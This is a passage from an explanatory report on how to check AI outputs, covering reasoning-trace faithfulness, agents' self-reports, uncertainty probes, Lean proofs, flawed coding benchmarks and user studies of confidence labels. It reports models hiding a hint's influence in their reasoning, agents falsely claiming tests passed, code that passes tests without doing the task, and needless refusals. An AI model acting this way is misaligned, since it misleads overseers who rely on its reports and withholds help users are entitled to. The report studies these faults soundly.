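$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the trace admits the influence}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

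If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the traces for 10 of those 40 include an acknowledgment of its influence, the rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on their answers.

A reasoning trace can look like an honest derivation when it isn't one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem given to a model with the hint "the answer is 4". An analysis of the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards, producing the intermediate value 0.8 because that would lead to 4, though the trace would have looked like an ordinary calculation to a reader.

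Reasoning models vary widely in how often their traces acknowledge hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Its own tests of 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six types of hint, found rates from 39.7% to about 90%. The paper also cites research showing that a trace can reflect a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, so the acknowledgement rate can understate how faithful traces are.

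Whether a model acknowledges using a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared eleven models on simple hints and on complex ones that take some work to use. Every model sometimes followed simple hints without saying so, some about ten times as often as others. Unacknowledged use of complex hints was rare once the researchers allowed for answers the models would have given anyway. The exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 percentage points above that baseline.

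The likely reason is that a model needs the trace to work out a complex hint but can use a simple one without it. Ordinary users tend to give simple hints, so someone who writes "I think it's B, but can you check?" may get an argument for B that never mentions her suggestion.

Traces also contain text that has no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept producing reasoning long after their answer was settled. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests for this by inserting errors into a trace and checking whether they change what follows. It links the trace's effect to the difficulty of the task.

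Even a perfectly faithful trace would not show whether the answer is right, since a model can faithfully report a bad argument. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, models also sometimes make a mistake in the trace and silently correct it, so a reader who spots the mistake may reject a correct answer. Faithfulness matters more for detecting improper influences on a model than for checking a date. Outsiders can't properly measure the faithfulness of many current commercial models' traces, because they see only summaries of them.

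### An agent's account of its own work

Agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and editing files, also produce self-reports about what they did. Lindsey tested a very simple version of this with Opus 4.1. The experimenter inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked about it. The model called it an accident. But when the experimenter also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model's account depended partly on its earlier internal state, and changing that state could make the account false.

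Many of an agent's claims don't require introspection. If an agent says it ran the tests and they passed, the command log shows whether it ran them and what they returned. A developer can compare final reports with logs and calculate the share of claimed successes that are false. Suppose an agent claims success on 90 tasks, and the logs show that in 9 of them the tests failed or never ran. Then 10% of its claims of success are false. That figure is more useful to the person relying on the reports than the agent's average honesty across everything it says, much of which nobody acts on. The log is also better evidence than the agent's answer to a follow-up question, which could be false too.

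### Reading the model instead of asking it

One way to avoid self-reports is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i .$$

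Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of zero. If six answers give one date, three give another and one gives a third, the entropy is about 0.90. Ten different dates give 2.30. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would score 1.10, the maximum for three answers, which correctly suggests that the model was guessing. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so anyone can use a rough version of it by asking the same question again in a new conversation. It requires several answers instead of one, and it can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

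Probes require access to the model's activations, but they can work from a single answer. A developer collects examples of two cases, such as true and false statements, records the model's activations for each example, and fits a classifier to tell the cases apart. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total flags a new statement as likely false. The probe learns whatever separates the examples, so it may fail on material unlike them.

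In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply both approaches to the narrower problem of whether a model should answer a question at all. They used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of questions. Some questions have no known answer, and others come with a text that lacks the necessary information.

Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues calculate a margin by taking the highest score among words that would begin an answer and subtracting the highest score among words that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means the model is about to answer. On one unanswerable question, a small Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, which made the top answering word about 26 times as probable as the top abstaining word.

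To find which components determine this margin, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and every other processing block. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure first to open all the gates and then to close them. Most gates opened and closed with the pressure. The components whose gates did not, typically about 5% of the total, make up what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit. Components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network. Those that promote abstaining tend to come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Even when Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the abstaining components by as much as 1,000, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

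They then trained a small classifier on the circuit's activations to decide when to abstain. The table shows its results and those of some alternatives they tested, averaged over the ten models. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a decision counts as correct if the system answers an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC | Right decisions |
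|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement among repeated answers | 0.53 | 55% |
| Multi-LLM | Agreement between different models | 0.67 | 67% |
| HaloScope | Classifier on activations | 0.71 | 67% |
| The model's own margin | Scores for the first word | 0.78 | 69% |
| HaMI | Classifier on activations at selected words | 0.84 | 79% |
| Commit-abstain classifier | Activations of the circuit | 0.86 | 81% |

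Semantic entropy did barely better than chance, but the test was a poor match for it. Entropy is zero whether a model says "I don't know" ten times or gives the right answer ten times, so the measure can't separate an unanswerable question from an easy one if the model handles both consistently. Nguyen and colleagues scored only the decision to answer or abstain. They did not test whether any of these methods can catch wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up most of the errors in a benchmark such as AA-Omniscience.

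The classifier's gain also came mainly from fewer needless refusals. The next table shows what the results imply for 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. The number of unanswerable questions that the classifier lets through is calculated from the published accuracy, assuming the tests contained as many answerable as unanswerable questions. That assumption fits the figures for the models' default behaviour.

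| | Model's own decision | Commit-abstain classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions refused | 32 | 13 |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 30 | about 25 |
| Unanswerable questions, as a share of those answered | 30% | about 22% |

Users would receive 19 more answers to answerable questions and about 5 fewer baseless ones. A developer who cared more about avoiding baseless answers could set a stricter threshold, but users would then lose some of those 19 extra answers. The classifier improved on the models' own decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of questions it was not trained on, about half its improvement on the original three.

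Other experiments have linked an internal signal more directly to false statements. Prasad and colleagues' probes at Goodfire and Terven and colleagues' selector both reduced the errors that users would see, although the selector failed on a second set of questions. Researchers trained both tools on large numbers of outputs they had labelled as right or wrong. The injection experiments used no such labels and did not measure errors in answers, so they provide no estimate of how many mistakes a model's own warnings would prevent. None of the probe studies tested whether users who saw the signal rejected more wrong answers.

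## Automated checks: proofs, software tests and citation checking

A probe or a model's stated confidence can suggest which answers are more likely to be wrong, but a user still needs to check whether a particular answer is right. For some kinds of work, a program can do much of that checking. Formal proof checking gives the strongest guarantee, followed by software tests. Programs that compare claims with their sources give a weaker guarantee because a language model usually makes the final judgement.

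### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. OpenAI uses one called Lean. The author writes the theorem as a precise statement, then gives a proof in which every step applies a fixed rule to axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. A core program called the kernel checks each step, and if one doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so a proof that passes can be reliable even if the language model that wrote it often makes mistakes.

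Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or add new axioms, but a program can search for both. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) looked at ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, and the metadata listed no such gaps in any of the main formal results. The audit also explains that a successful check establishes the formal statement, given the kernel, the definitions, the imported results and the axioms.

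The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. An AI system that adds too many conditions when it translates a theorem can likewise produce a statement that is true only because nothing meets those conditions. A familiar formula may also mean something different in Lean because of how its terms are defined. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, for instance, so 3 − 5 is defined as 0.

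Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions, but not the proof. This can save a lot of work. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a release of AI-written results in which the statements a person had to audit were a small fraction of the checked proof.

Developers have started to automate this step too. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026. An AI also reviews whether each formal statement in the registry fairly represents the informal one, though Palomar's policy says this is not expert review. LeanTrail, a tool described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), uses ordinary programs to find Lean statements that might match a theorem in a paper, then uses a language model to check whether they mean the same thing. The proof is still certain, but the claim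 that it proves the paper's theorem is only as reliable as the language model's check.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Roughly 42% of the main results have Lean formalisations, according to the repository's notes. OpenAI warns that some of the others could contain errors, whereas it formalised all ten of its August results and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

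OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts a day after publishing them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this figure counts only faults found almost immediately, so it isn't an error rate.

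Outsiders have so far examined only parts of the collection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

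Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A manuscript is almost impossible to check if experts can't follow it and it has no Lean proof.

An earlier exercise shows why a developer's own confidence is a poor substitute for expert review. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review. *A Human Audit* notes that one attempt, initially considered likely to be correct, was reassessed after experts criticised it.

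### When Lean checks a different argument

A Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that the written proof published with it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the true statement that

$$x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0 \quad\text{whenever } x\ge -1 .$$

GPT-6 Astra was asked to translate a wrong proof into Lean. The proof factored the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but at $x=0$ that product is −1 and the left side is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. A user who knew only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that her own argument was sound.

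They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced the proof in September 2026 and published a Lean version. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a solution using $m+4$ derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument.

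Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the Lean version, if it states the theorem correctly. But a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with $m+4$ derivatives has to check the written proof herself.

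Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This is a worst-case result, like the impossibility proofs about hallucination, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers fail.

### Software tests

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It guarantees less than a proof because it covers only those inputs, and the expected results may be wrong.

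SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, illustrates both weaknesses. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, but not the tests. The model's change passes if the tests for the fix succeed and the project's other tests still do. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

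| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests check for all three faults that the original change fixed, though the description covers only one.

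The audited problems were not typical of the set, because they were chosen from those a model kept failing. The faulty ones make up about 16% of the full 500, although the 362 that were not audited may contain more. Choosing problems this way works well for finding tests that reject correct code, but it tends to miss tests that accept bad code, since those make a problem look easy. Tests that accept bad code matter more to someone deciding whether to accept a program.

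OpenAI found both faults when it audited a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that weak tests would let an incomplete fix pass. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified.

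The best models had passed 80.3% of those 731 tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, such a model must have passed at least 10 faulty tasks for every 100 in the benchmark, or about one in eight of its passes. Some of those passes may reflect incomplete fixes. Others may reflect memory, if SWE-bench Verified is a guide. On that benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and the software version that had introduced it.

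Models sometimes pass a test without doing the task. If the tests for a sorting function use three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists will pass. Developers can make this harder by hiding some tests from the model and preventing it from editing the tests. An agent that writes its own tests can also build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests, so a pass shows only that the two agree.

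### Would maintainers accept the code?

Code can pass its tests and still be unsuitable for the project. An open-source project's maintainers decide whether to merge each proposed change, called a pull request or PR, into its code. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

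The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. Before the adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates for AI changes were between a third and a half of the test pass rates. After it, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests still would not have been merged.

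The maintainers rejected passing changes for three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the problem. Only the last two mean that the code doesn't work. A wordy fix that ignores the project's conventions takes up a maintainer's time, but it isn't false in the way an invented citation is. So fewer than half of the passing changes were actually wrong.

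METR's study also probably understates how well the agents would do in practice. They had one attempt each and could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. However, METR made the review more lenient than usual by telling the maintainers to ignore whether a change included proper tests.

### Checking claims against sources

Most text can't be tested by running it, so automated checkers compare it with sources. A typical checker splits the text into separate claims, retrieves evidence for each one, and asks a language model whether the evidence supports the claim.

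Each step can go wrong. Suppose an answer says that a drug halves the risk of stroke in patients over 70. If the first step drops the age limit, the checker tests a broader claim than the answer made. If the second step finds only the abstract of the cited study, which may omit the age limit, a correct claim may fail the check. In the last step, the model may accept as support a passage that only discusses the same drug and disease.

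Automated citation checking seems to work better when the checker reads more of the source. The *HalluHard* grader, which retrieves full texts, agreed with humans about 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. SAFE, which reads only search snippets, agreed less often.

How useful such a checker is to a reader depends on how many errors the text contains. The table uses an assumed accuracy of 88% on supported claims and 88% on unsupported claims.

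| Per 1,000 claims | 30% unsupported | 2% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 264 | 18 |
| False alarms | 84 | 118 |
| Errors missed | 36 | 2 |
| Unsupported, as a share of claims that pass | 5.5% | 0.3% |

About three-quarters of the warnings are correct in the first text, but seven out of eight are false alarms in the second. A reader who looks up every flagged claim in the second text still finds most of the errors by checking 136 claims instead of 1,000, so the checker is still useful for choosing what to read. It would be a bad tool for deleting claims automatically, because it would remove more than six supported claims for every unsupported one.

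Even a perfect checker of this kind would show only that the source supports the claim, and the source may be wrong or out of date. A court decision can support a legal claim word for word, but a lawyer who relies on it will be wrong if a higher court has since overturned it. Checking the claims in an answer also does not reveal important facts that the answer leaves out.

### AI systems as reviewers

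Developers also ask language models to review whole pieces of work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro allows a comparison with human review. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then ran tests and read code on each one, and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 as broken. In a separate review of the same 286 tasks, with five engineers for each task, the engineers labelled 249 as broken.

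The filter therefore raised at most 37 false alarms, about one in eight of the tasks it flagged. There may have been fewer, since OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. The engineers formed their own view first but could then consult the automated analysis, which may have increased agreement. Missed faults were the bigger weakness, as the agent review identified weak tests in only 4.1% of the benchmark, compared with the engineers' 9.4%. The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit doesn't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

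AI reviewers can also be very good at finding a specific fault. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which lemma in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof worried them and asked for discrepancies. In under four minutes, it located the difference between $m+4$ and $m+5$ derivatives and identified the lines of Lean code responsible. The answer to a general request for an opinion is harder to interpret. When the mathematician writing for ACS asked ChatGPT about the October manuscripts, it called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". Nobody has settled whether that verdict was correct, so it can't be counted as either a caught error or a false alarm.

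In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write research papers and gave them access to several AI reviewers. One reviewer was a copy of the agents' own model that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Another, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

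The stricter reviewer agreed with the human experts, who later rejected both papers, and it raised many of the same criticisms. But it listed the most damaging ones among many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the results can't show whether the reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything. A fair test would also need to include good papers.

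### Work without a mechanical check

Even when every mechanical check succeeds, some things about a paper remain unchecked. Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike any it has seen before. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6.

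They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done nearly all of the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments, and had supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. Rerunning the experiments automatically would have revealed little wrong.

The faults were in the reasoning. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The failed experiments were real, but they didn't support the conclusion. In the other project, the agent hand-picked the traits it tested its method on, and its own AI reviewer described them as the easiest possible case.

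Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all of the same failures. They chose the original authors as graders because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Experts who know a question well can judge more closely, but each review takes them days, so the study covered only two papers.

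## Experiments with people: sources and confidence signals

The experts who graded those AI-written papers spent days checking them, but most people have only a minute or two and whatever the product shows on screen, such as a link, a quoted passage or a confidence label. Experiments can test whether these aids help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers know in advance which answers are wrong. However, several of the experiments measured only trust.

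### The whole document, a passage or a justification

The most direct comparison comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 members of the American public and gave each of them 15 answers to check. An AI model had extracted the answers from three news articles about threatened animals, filling in fields such as the location of a study and its main finding. The model made no errors on these articles, so the researchers had it write plausible false answers and used them for about 30% of the answers shown. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the false answer to "digital technology used" was drones with thermal cameras instead of camera traps.

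One group of 54 people had the whole article as a searchable PDF. Another 54 saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method had picked as the closest match to the answer's wording. The remaining 54 saw a justification of the answer written by the model that had produced it. The last two groups could not open the article.

| | Whole article | Three passages | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
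| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The rates for wrong answers caught and right answers accepted follow from the published averages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

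Passages cut the time per answer by more than a quarter, and people judged about as accurately with them as with the article. People who read justifications accepted nearly every answer, and about a fifth of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with roughly a tenth in the other two groups. The share of correct judgements still did not differ significantly between any of the groups, because 70% of the answers were right and accepting nearly all the right ones almost made up for accepting more wrong ones.

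In terms of signal detection, sensitivity comes out at roughly 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with justifications. So the justifications did little to people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They mainly lowered the amount of evidence people wanted before accepting an answer. They did not save time in any useful sense either. At the speeds in the table, someone checking for an hour would catch about 26 errors with passages and about 17 with either the article or the justifications, despite getting through 80% more answers with justifications than with the article. (The published times cover only answers that people judged correctly, so these totals are rough.)

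People who used passages also rejected more right answers than people who used the whole article. If the same rates held for 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, a checker with passages would miss about 10 errors and reject about 150 right answers, while a checker with the whole article would miss about 13 errors and reject about 87 right answers.

Accuracy also varied by type of answer. For short answers, such as a location, it was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people were significantly less accurate with justifications than with the article. They were also less accurate with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues suggest that three paragraphs sometimes lacked the information needed to confirm a summary, and that people then preferred to reject it. They examined answer types only after the main analysis, so this evidence is weaker than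 the overall result.

The design probably made the justifications look worse than a genuine second opinion would. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they prompted the model to justify the answer. Participants who believed they were reading an independent check had good reason to accept it. For some wrong answers, the model did not follow the prompt and explained why the answer was wrong. The researchers kept those explanations, which may account for many of the errors that this group caught.

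The researchers also left out articles for which participants had hardly opened the aid, so the results describe people who looked at it. Even among them, the group that missed the most errors trusted the AI the most.

### Evidence on the same screen

Many people don't check sources unless an experiment requires it. In a 2025 question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. Even so, they relied less on wrong answers when those answers listed sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suggest that the links may have helped by looking credible, since the researchers had vetted them for accuracy. A chatbot's own links aren't vetted this way, and the *HalluHard* results show how often a real source fails to support the claim attached to it.

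In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's answer. They gave 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two evidence documents for each claim, then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research, with a limit of five minutes.

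Nearly two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and about a third of the verdicts they used were wrong. Holding back on a wrong verdict is a looser standard than catching the error, because participants could choose "do more research" without penalty and without saying what was wrong.

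The experiment independently varied whether the verdict was correct, how certain the system said it was, and what explanation participants saw. Some participants read why the system had reached its verdict, others read which parts of the evidence had made it more or less certain, and a control group saw only the verdict and the certainty percentage again. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. But having an explanation reduced the share of people who opened all the documents, from 83% in the control group to 55–57%.

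This seems to conflict with the CSIRO result, where participants who read justifications missed many errors. The results probably differ because those participants had nothing to compare the justifications with. In the fact-checking experiment, one person reported that reading the explanations sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic. But everyone in that experiment could open the evidence, so measuring how much it helped would require a group without it.

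Stated certainty did affect which verdicts participants used. They used 63% of the verdicts with a stated certainty above 50% and 47% of those below it, even though high certainty was as common among wrong verdicts as among right ones.

The number was also hard to interpret. The system judged one claim, that a windmill can never generate the energy used to build it, to be false "with 31% certainty". The researchers derived this figure from how evenly the model's probability was spread between "true" and "false". A reader who took it as the probability that the verdict was right would conclude that the claim was more likely true than false.

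Colour can direct attention to the evidence that most needs checking. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 26 creative professionals develop climate stories with an assistant that quoted from research documents. Each person worked once with numbered citations alone and once with coloured underlines added. A program compared each quotation with its source and underlined close matches in green, partial matches in yellow and weak ones in red. Clicking on a quotation opened the document at the right place.

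The researchers reviewed all 84 quotations that had a yellow or red warning underline and found that 79 were faulty, including 37 that the assistant had made up. The colours also drew attention to the doubtful text. Participants moved the cursor over each low-confidence quotation about 3.2 times on average, compared with 0.9 times for each high-confidence one.

Other signs of checking were weaker. Total hovers rose from 3.5 to 21.4 per person, but almost 95% of them were over the underlines, which the plain version didn't have. People opened an average of 2.6 sources with the underlines and 1.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract lists it as a finding. Trust rose from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7. The experiment found changes in attention and trust, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how many of the faulty quotations participants rejected, so we don't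 know whether the underlines helped them catch more errors.

### Confidence labels and percentages

A confidence label takes less effort to use than a source. Researchers from the University of Copenhagen and Meta tested several designs on 5,151 American AI users in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot exchange about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the designs showed the chatbot's confidence as a "high" or "low" label, the same label in a speech bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Other participants saw source icons, source icons with wording that matched the stated confidence, or no indicator.

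Participants were bad at spotting the errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose five times too high. High-confidence labels raised the accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77, so a label had about as much effect as whether the answer was true. The labels had a similar effect on ratings of right and wrong answers. They could not have helped anyone find the errors, because the researchers attached both high- and low-confidence labels to right and wrong answers alike. The experiment shows that people respond to such labels, so whether the labels help or harm would depend on their accuracy.

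People rated the combination of sources and confidence-matched wording highest for giving them enough information to judge an answer. It scored 3.50 out of 5, significantly above the speech bubble's 3.34. But the wording in this test was no guide to whether an answer was correct. For the plant question, the low-confidence wording warned that few sources gave the same instructions, while the high-confidence wording claimed that plant experts agreed, even when the advice was wrong.

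Once participants learnt whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Trust fell furthest when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong. The researchers asked participants for ratings but never had them accept or reject an answer, so they measured changes only in trust and perceived accuracy.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users before the experiment. The interviewees wanted sources, preferably with the relevant excerpt beside the claim, but admitted that they might not open them. One said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush. The experiment used screenshots without working links, so it could not test whether people would open a source.

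The interviewees also disagreed about what a confidence figure meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had double-checked, so she would not need to. A user with that belief would check less after seeing "85%" than one who expected 15 wrong answers in every 100.

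### Why an accurate percentage may not settle a single answer

Suppose a chatbot shows 85% confidence on 80 answers and 30% on another 20, and both figures are accurate. Then 68 of the first 80 answers are right, and 6 of the other 20 are.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68 | 12 |
| 30% | 6 | 14 |

The figures help a user decide which answers to check first. By checking only the 20 low-confidence answers, she could catch 14 of the 26 errors. But the other 12 errors are marked 85%, the same as the 68 right answers, so she can't tell them apart by the figure. Accepting an answer at 85% makes sense if a wrong answer does less than about 5.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true for plant care, but she has to look up a drug dose anyway, so the figure saves her no work there.

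Like the conformal guarantees, a percentage can be accurate on average but too high for some kinds of question, such as those about rare diseases. A source has the advantage of letting the user check the particular answer, here the dose, if the source is reliable and she reads it.

### What later work changed about hedging

Chatbots can also express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues studied people who looked up medical information with an AI search engine that expressed uncertainty sometimes in the first person and sometimes impersonally. According to a summary in Do and Geyer's *Hide or Highlight* (2025), first-person hedges reduced reliance on wrong answers and improved people's own judgements, which is evidence that the hedges did more than change people's trust. But the effects depended heavily on the phrasing, and a hedge can also make people more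 cautious about right answers.

Later experiments looked more closely at whether models expressed doubt in the right places. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of earlier research, describes work by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) that adjusted a model's wording to match its internal confidence. People then became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the chatbot study by Warren and colleagues, the confidence-matched wording had no link to correctness and mainly affected people's impressions.

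The difference matters to someone who uses hedges to decide what to check. If a chatbot gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and hedges 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, she can find 21 errors by checking the 35 hedged answers. If it hedges half of each, she has to check 50 answers to find 15 errors, no better than choosing 50 at random. A user who distrusts every hedged answer will accept fewer wrong answers in both cases, but in the second she rejects right answers at the same rate as wrong ones.

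Other signals of doubt have also produced this general caution in experiments. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Bo and colleagues (2025) gave 400 people AI advice on questions from a law school admission test and on estimating quantities in images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlights on words the model was uncertain about, and some got advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each method reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the test. But people generally did not get better at deciding when to rely on the advice, and some grew more confident after deciding badly.

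### Highlighting doubtful text or removing it

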